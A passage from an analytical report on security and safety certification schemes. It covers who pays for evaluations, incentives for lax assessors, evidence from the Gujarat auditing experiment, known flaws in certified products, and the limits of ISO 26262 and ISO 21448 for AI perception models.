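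The lecture puts the duration at four to six months for EAL2 and one to two years for EAL4. Other estimates vary, partly because people start counting at different points. GAO found that vendors count from the day they decide to seek a certificate, while laboratories count from contract signing to the end of testing. Vendors took about six months on average just to prepare the documents. A Cisco manager quoted in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006) said that 10 to 18 months was common and that six months should be the limit. An advertisement from the laboratory QIMA, *Common Criteria in 2026*, offers EAL4+ evaluations within four months, but the laboratory also sells help with finding gaps before the formal evaluation begins.

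The cost per unit depends on how many units the vendor sells. A €500,000 evaluation adds five cents to the price of each chip if the maker sells ten million, but €250 to the price of each firewall if the vendor sells 2,000. A 2020 presentation on ENISA's website puts the average across all certified products far below €1, mostly because there are so many smartcards and chips.

Certifiers do not seem to publish typical fees or durations for IEC 62443 or ISO 26262. The table shows who pays for each part of the work.

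| | Common Criteria | IEC 62443 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the evidence | The vendor, often through consultants | The supplier, sometimes with a paid gap analysis | The supplier, as part of development |
| Examining the product | The vendor pays the laboratory | The supplier pays the certifier or laboratory | The supplier pays its own staff or an outside firm |
| Deciding on the certificate | Usually a government agency, which may charge a fee | The certifier, out of the supplier's fee | The outside firm, if the supplier wants a certificate |
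| Typical fee | About $100,000 to $750,000 for EAL2 to EAL4 | Not published | Not published |

Preparing for an evaluation can also create a conflict of interest. Larsen and colleagues found that many vendors in the US scheme hired a separate group at the evaluating laboratory to write their evidence. The rules allowed this if the laboratory could show that the two groups were separate. These vendors therefore paid the same company to write the documents and to judge them. The people Larsen and colleagues consulted considered the conflict-of-interest rules weak and wanted them strengthened, among other changes.

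### Why a lax laboratory can win business

Suppose two licensed laboratories bid to evaluate the firewall. One is known for asking awkward questions and the other for finishing quickly. The vendor would get the same certificate either way, and few buyers check which laboratory did the work. The vendor will therefore choose the faster one, unless it wants to learn about its product's weaknesses. The stricter laboratory and any others competing for the same work then have to relax their standards or lose business.

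Anderson and Fuloria call this a race to the bottom and compare it to A-levels, the exams that British pupils take at the end of school. Competing companies sell the exams, and schools tend to choose the ones they think are easiest. Universities could give less weight to the easy ones, but they are reluctant to favour one company's exams over another's because the government regulates them all. Licensing laboratories can have the same effect. Buyers take every licensed laboratory to be good enough, so a strict one gets little credit.

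There is some evidence that this happens in product evaluation. Murdoch and colleagues report that laboratories with high standards complain that those standards lose them business. These laboratories have an interest in saying so, and the paper gives no figures.

A laboratory that cares only about money will stay strict if the penalty it expects for being lax is greater than what it gains:

*chance of discovery × chance of a sanction once discovered × cost of the sanction > gain from being lax*

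Suppose a laboratory earns an extra €250,000 a year in profit by being lax, from vendors that would otherwise go elsewhere, and saves €50,000 by skipping work. Losing its licence would cost it €6 million in future profits. The table uses these invented numbers to compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Chance of discovery | Chance of a sanction | Cost of the sanction | Expected penalty | Gain from being lax | Result |
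|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authority hardly ever revokes a licence | 20% | 5% | €6 million | €60,000 | €300,000 | Lax |
| More checks and a real risk of revocation | 50% | 20% | €6 million | €600,000 | €300,000 | Strict |
| Frequent checks and short suspensions | 80% | 50% | €1 million | €400,000 | €300,000 | Strict |
| The authority assigns the laboratory | 20% | 5% | €6 million | €60,000 | €50,000 | Strict, narrowly |

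In the first row, the most severe penalty has little effect because the authority almost never imposes it. A suspension is much less severe but deters the laboratory better, because the authority is willing to use it. In the last row, the penalty is as weak as in the first, but vendors can no longer reward a lax laboratory with their business, so the laboratory's only gain from being lax is the work it avoids.

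The condition leaves out professional pride, and some vendors want a hard examination. A chipmaker that sells to banks, for example, may want one if its customers know the laboratories well.

### PIN terminals and tachographs

Customers in shops type their card's PIN into a terminal called a PIN entry device. A Protection Profile for these devices required that tampering with one cost a criminal at least $25,000. Researchers at Cambridge, including Murdoch and Anderson, tested the two most common models and found both easy to defeat.

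One of them, the Ingenico i3300, had a compartment at the back in which a criminal could hide a recording device. Murdoch and colleagues explain that the criminal needed only to cut a small hole in the case and hook a paperclip onto a wire that carried PINs and card details unencrypted. The criminal could then make a magnetic-stripe copy of the card and use it in cash machines that did not yet read chips. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks before the researchers published theirs.

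Vendors advertised the terminals as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the i3300, but no government certifier had reviewed its work. APACS, the British banks' trade body, ran the scheme and called the devices "Common Criteria evaluated" rather than "certified". It kept the reports and the laboratory's name confidential, so the authorities could not easily discipline the laboratory and other customers could not avoid it. GCHQ, the British agency in charge of Common Criteria, disclaimed responsibility because nobody had applied to it for a certificate.

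The case shows how easily a scheme can use the Common Criteria name without its main safeguard, government review. A government reviewer might also have missed the compartment, but would have known who did the evaluation.

GCHQ's part in an earlier dispute reflects less well on the official scheme. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs were insecure and would favour French suppliers. According to Anderson and Fuloria, the French responded by writing a Protection Profile that suited their industry and having an English laboratory evaluate it. Challenging the evaluation would have undermined confidence in the British government's own licensing system, and the government let the proposals through, accepting some loss of road safety.

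This account comes from Anderson's own book, and the governments involved might describe the events differently. But the problem would arise in any scheme whose authority both licenses laboratories and promotes their work abroad, because punishing one laboratory casts doubt on the certificates of all the others.

A laboratory can also be lenient because it does not know the subject. Iceland set up a national medical database in the late 1990s despite opposition from most of its doctors. The database's promoters chose a laboratory with little relevant expertise to evaluate the Security Target. The document covered passwords and audit logs but left out the much harder problem of stopping users from working out facts about individual patients by combining permitted queries.

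In 2009 Anderson and Fuloria knew of no Common Criteria laboratory that had lost its licence, even when flaws later came to light in products it had evaluated. Murdoch and colleagues still knew of none in 2012. Authorities may have persuaded poor laboratories to leave quietly, but that would do little to deter other laboratories, because they would not hear about it.

### Breast implants and the liability of certifiers

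Courts can punish a certifier even if its supervisor does not. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP's implants. TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that assessed PIP's quality system, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 but did not test the implants or inspect the business records, which could have shown what silicone PIP was buying. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

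A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland, and in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in her case that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. They did have to act on evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability to national law, and the patient lost in Germany, but the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021. TÜV Rheinland has maintained that PIP deceived it too.

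So the same certifier could face very different penalties for the same work, depending on where the injured person sued. The threat of liability also came more than ten years after the first visits. Liability probably deters certifiers best when the law states clearly what they must check. The EU's current regulation on medical devices does this to some extent by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

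### Assessors on the manufacturer's payroll

The conflict is more direct if the assessor is the manufacturer's employee. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve some of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. These employees helped certify the 737 MAX, which had new software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings activated it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

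A US House committee's 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. The FAA had also handed much of the work on MCAS to Boeing without fully understanding how the system worked. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Delegation was therefore only part of the problem, since the pilots could have deceived an independent laboratory too.

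The FAA would have struggled without Boeing's engineers, who knew the aircraft far better than the agency's own staff did. Congress kept the arrangement, but in 2020 it passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the company employees who act on its behalf and forbids managers from interfering with their work. ISO 26262 also allows internal assessors, but it has no outside authority like the FAA that an assessor under pressure could turn to.

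### An experiment with polluting factories

These cases show that conflicts of interest can do harm, but not how often they do or whether a different way of paying would help. The best evidence on both comes from *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment that changed how factories in the Indian state of Gujarat got their environmental auditors.

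From 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat needed a yearly audit by a private firm that they chose and paid themselves. The auditors measured air and water pollution in three seasons each year and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for false reports.

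Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper one cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors were presumably reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and included 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly selected 233 of them for a new system with four elements:

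- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

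The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of these plants, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

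| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor and the fund paid |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some false reporting continued, as the 39% in the table shows.

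Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in 2010. These firms reported higher pollution at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The same firms behaved differently under different incentives, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining the new system.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which rarely closed plants that were slightly over a limit but often closed those that exceeded it more than tenfold. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the effect to 0.11 standard deviations,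 so a few extreme readings account for part of the average.

The experiment could not separate the effects of the four elements, because each plant got all of them or none. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when auditors began to receive bonuses for accuracy, which suggests the bonuses mattered. The researchers think higher pay alone would have achieved little, since auditors could have kept the money and gone on inventing readings. They estimate a net benefit of about $6,000 per plant but call the figure tentative. They also warn that auditors and back-checkers might begin to collude if the system ran longer than two years.

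The team ran a second experiment at the same time, in which government inspectors visited some plants about four times a year instead of twice. According to the team's policy report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), these inspectors found more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution. More inspections were apparently not enough to reduce pollution when several steps still lay between finding a violation and imposing a penalty.

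India adopted national rules for environmental audits in 2025. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) reports that the rules assign auditors at random. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* says only that random assignment is possible, and argues that the system also needs pooled payment, rotation and penalties. At the end of 2025, the environment ministry was still selecting the agency that would run the system.

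### What Gujarat can show about product certification

The experiment is good evidence that licensing and rotation can fail if clients still choose and pay their assessors. It does not show that Common Criteria laboratories are as unreliable as Gujarat's auditors were. A national authority reviews each laboratory's report before issuing a certificate, whereas Gujarat's regulator barely read the audits.

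Back-checks would also be harder. A college can repeat a pollution reading in a short visit, and a large difference suggests that the auditor was careless or dishonest. A second laboratory could repeat some of the prescribed tests on the firewall just as easily. But if it found a flaw that the first had missed, it might simply have been luckier or thought of a different attack.

A scheme could get around this by planting flaws. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which a supervisor secretly changes something at random and checks whether the agent reports it. The authority could send a laboratory a firewall with several hidden weaknesses and count how many the laboratory finds. The laboratory must not know about the test, so a vendor would have to cooperate, but a few such tests a year could be a better measure of a laboratory's competence than its paperwork.

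Random assignment would need some changes too. A laboratory that specialises in firewalls may not have the laser needed to attack a smartcard, so the authority would have to choose among laboratories with the right skills. Complicated products also take time to learn, and for these the researchers suggest assigning an auditor for longer than one year. Similarly, a laboratory might keep a product for several versions before the authority assigned a different laboratory.

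Certification schemes could immediately copy one part of the study by comparing the price of each evaluation with what the prescribed tests should cost to run. A price below that cost deserves a closer look, although the laboratory may just be efficient.

### Safeguards that leave the manufacturer in charge

A separate certifier is the most important existing safeguard in Common Criteria, because it does not need to win the vendor's next contract. But it needs enough reviewers to keep up with the laboratories. A reviewer with too many files is likely to check the laboratory's paperwork and accept its test results without examining them. GAO found that the US scheme lost about ten of its reviewers in the 2005 fiscal year. The number of evaluations was growing rapidly, and a new reviewer took one to two years to train. Vendors' money had paid for the laboratories to expand, but the reviewers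 depended on a government budget. The scheme planned to ask for a law that would let it recover its costs.

Licensing laboratories works only if the authority is prepared to punish them. Short, public suspensions seem more useful than the threat of revocation, because they don't put a laboratory out of business or discredit the whole scheme.

Publication makes it more likely that somebody will notice poor work. GAO recommended that the US scheme consider publishing summary figures on the flaws that evaluations found and the fixes that followed. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and laboratories had prevented the scheme from collecting these figures. Figures for each laboratory would be even more useful, because they would give buyers and the authority a reason to question a laboratory that hardly ever found a flaw, although it might just have unusually good clients.

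A strict assessor can benefit from its reputation if buyers pay attention to it. Even in Gujarat, the researchers found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They also think a market with a few large firms gives better incentives than one with many small ones, because each firm has more to lose. But given recent history in the United States, they doubt that these incentives are enough without supervision.

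### Payment by buyers, insurers or a levy

Most credit rating agencies charge the companies they rate, but some charge investors instead. Duflo and colleagues cite a study that compared ratings of the same companies from one agency of each kind. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that fees influenced its judgement, though the companies in those cases may also have differed in other ways.

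A large buyer could pay for evaluations directly. Some people Larsen and colleagues consulted wanted the US Department of Defense to do this for any product it was considering, and to let other buyers benefit. This would also help small vendors, whom the fee can keep out of the market. Without a buyer of that size, each customer has a reason to wait for another to pay. A buyer that has already chosen a product may also want it to pass the evaluation.

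An insurer that has to pay for losses has a better reason to want an accurate assessment than an assessor paid by the manufacturer, which is why fire insurers supported Underwriters' Laboratories. Insurers could also support the testing of industrial equipment, but only if their policies covered enough of the damage and they could tell which products had contributed to it. It isn't certain that either condition holds for cyberattacks.

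A levy would come closest to the Gujarat system. Every firewall maker would pay a small percentage of its sales into a fund. The scheme owner would assign a laboratory to each product and pay it a rate that covered the work, with extra pay for accuracy. Makers and their customers would still bear the cost, but no maker could choose an easier laboratory. But the scheme owner would control both the rates and the assignments. If it set rates too low, laboratories would test less thoroughly, and if it was slow to assign them, makers would have no alternative but to wait.

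Anderson and Fuloria would rather not have an authority with that much power over industrial control. They think regulating certifiers is "very likely to be a bad idea" and want plant owners to choose among competing certifiers. That would help a small waterworks less than it would help Shell.

The main argument for letting manufacturers pay is that it reduces delays, since even an honest examination is of little use to a buyer if the product is obsolete by the time it ends. Vendors had waited years for the NSA's own engineers, whereas commercial laboratories could hire more evaluators as demand grew. By 2006, vendors in the US scheme could choose among ten laboratories, and five to seven new products were entering evaluation each month.

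Murdoch and colleagues accept that there were good economic reasons for the change, but suggest that manufacturers should perhaps not be completely free to choose the laboratory, or the type and level of certification, when other people have to rely on the result. This seems right, because the extra capacity came from the manufacturers' money and did not depend on their freedom to choose. A scheme could assign the laboratory and still charge the manufacturer, starting with products such as payment terminals, where the people who lose money have no say in the purchase.

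## Whether certified products are safer

The clearest way to find out would be an experiment like the one in Gujarat. A scheme would take a few dozen similar firewalls, certify a randomly chosen half and have equally skilled researchers spend the same amount of time attacking each one. Nobody seems to have done this. The next best evidence would be a comparison of certified and uncertified products of the same kind, with similar numbers of users and people looking for flaws. These numbers matter because a count of known flaws depends heavily on how hard people have looked. An operating system on a billion computers will have more known flaws than an obscure one, even if its code is better.

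Few studies come close to testing whether certification makes products safer. Most of the evidence compares certified products with each other or describes individual failures, and neither kind can show the effect of certification.

### Known flaws in Common Criteria products

The largest study, *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues at Masaryk University in Czechia, 2023), searched for known vulnerabilities in every product with a Common Criteria certificate. It found that 88 of 1,631 active certificates (5%) and 274 of 3,725 archived ones (7%) matched at least one vulnerability.

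These percentages depend on how the team matched vulnerabilities to products. The US National Vulnerability Database links each vulnerability to records that name the affected vendor, product and version. The records don't mention certificates, so the team wrote software to match them to certified products by name. The vendor must be identical, and the first two numbers of the version must match, so a flaw in version 5.1 counts against a certified version 5.1.2. The software then counts the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one name into the other, and accepts the match if the count is low enough.

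Two researchers checked the matches for 100 randomly chosen certificates and judged 89% of the matches correct. This figure, called precision, does not account for matches the software missed. The software found a product record for only 684 certificates, or 13%. The database may list the other products under different names or not include them, so the true number of affected products is probably higher. The software also overcounts, because it includes flaws in parts of a product that the vendor left out of the evaluation.

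About 59% of the vulnerabilities became public after certification, so evaluators could not have looked them up, though a deeper search might have found some. The other 41% were already public. Many of these may have been harmless in the certified version, because the vendor had patched them or they lay outside the evaluation. But one vendor did not fix three of the already public flaws until three years after certification.

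### Higher levels and less severe flaws

The team also tested whether products that evaluators had examined more deeply had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. It counted only vulnerabilities published while the product's certificate was valid and calculated Spearman's rank correlation, rho, which ranges from −1 to 1. A negative value means that products examined more deeply tended to have fewer or less severe vulnerabilities.

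| What the level grades | Rho with number of flaws | Rho with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation as a whole (EAL) | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN) | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Test coverage (ATE_COV) | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Independent testing (ATE_IND) | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Functional specification (ADV_FSP) | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Handling of reported flaws (ALC_FLR) | 0.06 | 0.14 |

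The EAL had no detectable relationship with the number of flaws. Products with a higher EAL tended to have less severe flaws, and this correlation (−0.28) is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper calls correlations of this size strong, which seems generous, because the EAL accounts for only about 8% of the variation in how products rank on severity (−0.28 squared is about 0.08).

The last row shows a slight positive correlation. The team tested only for negative correlations, so this may mean nothing. But vendors with a good procedure for handling reports may also publish more of their flaws, which would make them look worse in data like these.

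The correlations all exclude smartcards. The database contained only two distinct vulnerabilities for them, affecting 23 certificates, because the smartcard industry mostly reports flaws through other channels. Nearly all smartcards are certified at EAL4 or above, so including them would have made high levels look safer than they are. Excluding them was sensible, but smartcards and related chips account for 32.8% of all certificates, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a page of statistics from the project. The results therefore provide little evidence about the products that get the most demanding evaluations.

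Even a much stronger correlation would not show that certification helps, because every product in the data has a certificate. Suppose the maker of a small encryption device chooses EAL4 and the maker of an office printer chooses EAL2. The device may have less severe flaws because it is simpler, or because its maker was more careful to begin with. It may also be so expensive and rare that few researchers have tried to break it.

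The results also seem to depend on the method. *Analyzing the security certifications landscape* (Jančár, Švenda and colleagues, 2022), a presentation of interim results, matched vulnerabilities to 615 of 5,107 certificates, a far higher share than in the later paper. Rho was −0.12 for the number of flaws and −0.15 for severity. The later paper found a weaker relationship with number and a stronger one with severity.

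The team does not seem to have published newer vulnerability counts. The latest paper listed on the sec-certs *Research* page is from 2025 and covers how certificates refer to one another. A March 2026 talk (Matyas and Svenda, 2026, in *sec-certs*) focuses on the same subject.

In the 2023 study, the most common weaknesses in certified products were buffer overflows, poor input checking and leaks of sensitive information. The study also compared certified products with open-source software, using an earlier study. The eight most common weaknesses in the open-source software were all among the top 15 for certified products. Certified products thus seem to have much the same kinds of weaknesses as other software, though this does not show whether they have them as often.

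An older study suggests that what a vendor does after certification may affect a product's security. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier found known vulnerabilities in 25% of the EAL4+ certified databases whose vendors had their updates checked under the certificate-maintenance procedure, and in 85% of the others. The samples were probably small, and the maintained products may have been newer, which would have given researchers less time to find flaws in them.

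### Flaws that high-level evaluations missed

Individual failures can show whether evaluators had examined the part that failed, but not how often certification fails. Evaluators had not examined the part that failed in the IBM 4758. In four later cases, the flawed code was part of a certified product.

ROCA, published in 2017, was a flaw in an Infineon software library that generates RSA keys. An RSA public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and the key is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. The library chose primes with a hidden structure that made them much easier to work out, so an attacker could calculate a private key from the public one. Matyas and Svenda, who helped discover the flaw, say it affected more than a billion devices.

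The certificates were wrong about something they covered. The library was an optional part of the certified chips, and the certificates named its exact version. Patel points out that the evaluators had also considered highly capable attackers.

Certification also helped the flaw spread. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of trust*, found that 77 other certified products referred, directly or through another product, to one of the vulnerable chips. The evaluators of those products could reuse the chip's results, so they had little reason to examine the library again. This makes the first evaluation very important. In November 2023, 23% of smartcards with valid certificates relied on just ten chips.

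Estonia's identity cards used one of the affected chips. An Austrian health-service provider filed an incident report that went to all EU members in June 2017, but the report named two other card products and a company that had built on Infineon's chips, not Infineon. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until early September, shortly before local elections in which people could use them to vote online. The elections went ahead, and in November the government suspended the digital functions of about 760,000 cards until their holders updated them.

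The certificates could have helped Estonia find out sooner, but only if an expert had realised that the library was the problem and searched for every chip that contained it. The references from the two products in the Austrian report lead to more than a hundred certificates, but not to Estonia's, because its card used a different chip with the same library.

The other three flaws affected ECDSA, a method of signing data. For each signature, the device picks a new secret number *k* and calculates

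*s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N*

Here *d* is the private key, *h* is a digest of the message, *N* is a public constant, and *r* and *s* make up the signature. An attacker who learns *k* can rearrange the equation to get the private key:

*d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod N*

Even a few bits of *k* from each of several signatures can be enough to recover the private key. The device must therefore hide all of *k*, even from someone who measures the calculation's timing or electromagnetic emissions.

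TPM-Fail, published in 2019, was a timing leak in trusted platform modules (TPMs), which protect cryptographic keys in computers. One affected chip, from STMicroelectronics, had a Common Criteria certificate that covered a vulnerable version of its firmware. The leak was in signing, one of a TPM's main functions, so evaluators had no good reason to pass over it. The TPM-Fail paper identified one affected certificate, and the Masaryk team later found six.

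Minerva, also from 2019, was a similar leak in a smartcard called Athena IDProtect. The card used a certified cryptographic library from Atmel. The library's Security Target described secure functions, which were protected against this kind of measurement, and fast functions, which were not. The card's developers had probably used the fast ones by mistake. Atmel's certificate was therefore accurate, but the card's own evaluators should have caught the mistake, because they had to check that the card used certified parts as instructed.

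*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that Infineon's ECDSA code took a varying amount of time to calculate *k⁻¹*. An attacker with a probe next to the chip needs only a few minutes of measurements to extract the key. Roche demonstrated this on a YubiKey, a small device for logging in to online accounts. Computing the key from the measurements took about 24 hours, and he estimates that basic equipment costs about €10,000.

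The flaw had existed for 14 years, during which the chips and the vulnerable part of the library went through about 80 evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for the others. Evaluators probably did not start from scratch each time, because they can reuse results from earlier versions. Roche also needed two years to develop the attack, longer than any laboratory could spend on one product. But he spent much of that time working out how Infineon's code behaved, and evaluators at these grades should have had a considerable advantage because they can consult the source code.

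Infineon has since fixed the library. According to heise online's *EUCLEAK*, some products certified by Germany's BSI apparently met the security criteria only after a software update and had to be certified again.

These cases are good evidence that a product with the highest grades can still be vulnerable to the attacks those grades cover. They are weak evidence against certification itself, because uncertified products can have the same flaws. The team that discovered Minerva found similar leaks in five software libraries, including the one that came with Java. Researchers could learn more about whether certified products are safer by running the same tests on representative samples of certified and uncertified cryptographic code.

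### Certified industrial controllers

The main evidence on industrial equipment comes from OT:ICEFALL, a project by the security company Forescout. In *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) examined 45 product families from ten large vendors, including Siemens, Honeywell and Emerson. They chose products that were common in the networks of Forescout's customers and reverse-engineered their software.

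The researchers reported 53 flaws, and every family had at least one that they considered trivial. The total later reached 61, according to Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL*. Some products sent passwords unencrypted or had passwords that the customer could not change. Of the devices whose update procedure the researchers could check, 78% did not verify a cryptographic signature on new firmware, so an attacker who could reach the update function might install altered firmware.

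Forescout sells products that monitor such networks, so it benefits from showing that controllers are insecure. Vendors still disputed 10 to 15 of the flaws after discussing them with the researchers. However, the US cybersecurity agency took the results seriously enough to publish advisories on how to reduce the risks (CISA, 2022).

Wetzels and colleagues found that 74% of the product families had at least one of four security certificates: ISASecure's component certificate, ISASecure's system certificate, Achilles, or CSPN, a French certificate for IT products. Only the two ISASecure certificates are based on IEC 62443, and the 74% figure does not separate them from the other two.

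It also does not show how often the certificate covered the flawed function. Wetzels and colleagues say that some evaluations left out large parts of a product, such as the vendor's own protocols for programming a controller. Those certificates were accurate but not very useful. They also say that some certified products had flaws that an IEC 62443 evaluation should have caught.

Part 4-2 requires a device to check the authenticity of updates only at security level 2 (SL2) and above, so a controller with unsigned firmware could properly get a certificate at SL1. But even SL1 requires users to log in, so a controller that accepts commands from anyone on the network should fail if the evaluation covers that connection.

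Such a controller could still pass if the certifier checks only that the login exists. Suppose an engineer has to enter a password in the vendor's programming software before changing the pump speed. A certifier tries a wrong password, sees the software refuse it, and records a pass. But if only the software checks the password, an intruder can write a program that sends commands straight to the controller. The certifier would have to study the messages between the software and the controller to discover this, as the researchers did.

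OT:ICEFALL is therefore good evidence that certificates did not keep basic flaws out of widely used industrial products. It can't show whether certified products are better than uncertified ones, because every product family had at least one flaw. Comparing the number and severity of flaws in each family would be more informative, but the comparison would have to allow for age, since many plants run equipment designed before the current certificates existed.

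### Cars developed to ISO 26262

Public data are even less useful for judging whether ISO 26262 makes cars safer. Certification is voluntary and no public register lists which systems follow the standard, so researchers cannot easily separate cars with compliant steering from those without it.

It is hard to tell from recalls whether following ISO 26262 makes cars safer. In early 2025, for example, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars in the United States because electronic components in the power steering could fail and leave the driver without assistance. US rules require the manufacturer to describe the defect and the remedy, but not to state whether the supplier followed ISO 26262 or what ASIL the steering had. A recall also depends on somebody noticing the defect, so a company that monitors its cars closely may recall more of them.

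Comparing cars from before and after the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011 would not show whether the standard made them safer. Cars now have much more electronics and software, so the number of electronic faults could rise even if the standard made each system safer. Most large carmakers also adopted the standard at around the same time, so there are few similar cars built without it to compare against.

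Manufacturers have better data than the public. They can compare the hardware failure rates they calculated with warranty claims and parts returned from the field. If the calculation predicts 50 steering failures in a million cars and workshops report 500, either the calculation or the design is wrong. If manufacturers published these comparisons, outsiders could test the hardware targets, but they would learn less about software errors. Surveys of engineers could show whether the standard has changed how companies work, but not whether there are fewer accidents.

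### Flaws fixed before certification

Defenders of certification can fairly object that data on known vulnerabilities include only the flaws that certification missed. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the vendor fixes it, the flaw never reaches a public database. US officials told GAO that evaluations led to an average of two or three fixes each, and these fixes would not appear in the Masaryk study.

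Patel's account of laboratory work suggests what these fixes might be. An evaluator may find that a firewall accepts an outdated encryption protocol that the vendor says it rejects, or trusts a revoked digital certificate. Patel also thinks the search for publicly known vulnerabilities reliably catches old flaws in bundled software, if the vendor gives the laboratory an honest list of what the product contains. Buyers benefit from this even if the laboratory would never find something like EUCLEAK.

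Certification can also improve a product before the laboratory tests it. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues suggest that vendors may develop a product more strictly, or add protections, to pass. Some vendors with poor products may not apply.

Published certification documents can help researchers trace a vulnerability to its source. When researchers discovered Minerva, Athena no longer existed and they had no source code to study, but they traced the leak to Atmel's library through the card's certification documents. Attackers can use these documents too. Researchers who broke Google's Titan security key in 2021 used certification reports to find smartcards with similar chips that were easier to practise on.

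None of this shows how large the benefit is. Some fixes correct only a document, and vendors would have found some of the flaws themselves. A scheme could measure the benefit by keeping a copy of each product as the vendor first submitted it. An independent team would then spend equal time attacking that copy and the certified version, without knowing which was which. If the team broke into both equally often, the evaluation would have added little security. This comparison would miss improvements the vendor made before applying, but it would avoid the need to find a similar uncertified product.

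## Existing certification for AI

Nobody can yet study whether certified AI is safer, because hardly any certificates cover how an AI system behaves. Most certificates available to AI companies cover how a company develops or manages its systems.

### Pedestrian detection and ISO 26262

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her earlier movement. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

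ISO 26262 is about malfunctions, and the sensors had not failed. Engineers could say that not allowing for such pedestrians was a design error, which the standard does cover. But a perception model, the learned software that turns camera images into a list of objects, recognises most people and can miss a few even when it is working as its developers built it and nobody made an identifiable mistake.

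ISO 26262 also calls for written software requirements, each traced to code and tests. For a pedestrian detector, engineers would have to define what a pedestrian looks like in an image, including wheelchair users, children in costumes and people carrying furniture. Nobody can write a complete definition, so engineers train the model on examples instead. The trained model has no specific code for recognizing wheelchair users that a reviewer could check.

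Some of the standard's measures of testing are of little use for such a model. Testers of conventional software record how much of the code their tests have run, because an untested branch may hide an error. A neural network performs nearly the same calculations on every image, so testing it on a single photograph can run almost all of its code but reveal little about how it will handle the next one.

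### What the newer standards add

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that a system causes while working as designed, as well as foreseeable misuse by drivers. A team developing automatic braking would list conditions that could make the detector fail, such as low sun, or dark clothing on a wet road. For each one, it might retrain the model, add a radar or switch the function off. It would then test the car in known hazardous situations and use road driving and simulation to look for others.

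The team has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable, and showing that it has reached that level is hard. Suppose it accepts one dangerous missed pedestrian in 100 million kilometres. If such misses happen at random at a rate of λ per kilometre, the chance of driving *n* kilometres without one is *e*^(−λn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, the team needs this chance to be at most 0.05, which gives

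*n ≥ 3/λ*, approximately.

The team would therefore have to drive 300 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. A hundred test cars, each driving 100,000 kilometres a year, would take 30 years. Retraining the model could change how it behaves on any road, so strictly speaking the count would start again. Developers rely heavily on simulation for this reason, but they need separate evidence that the model misses simulated pedestrians about as often as real ones.

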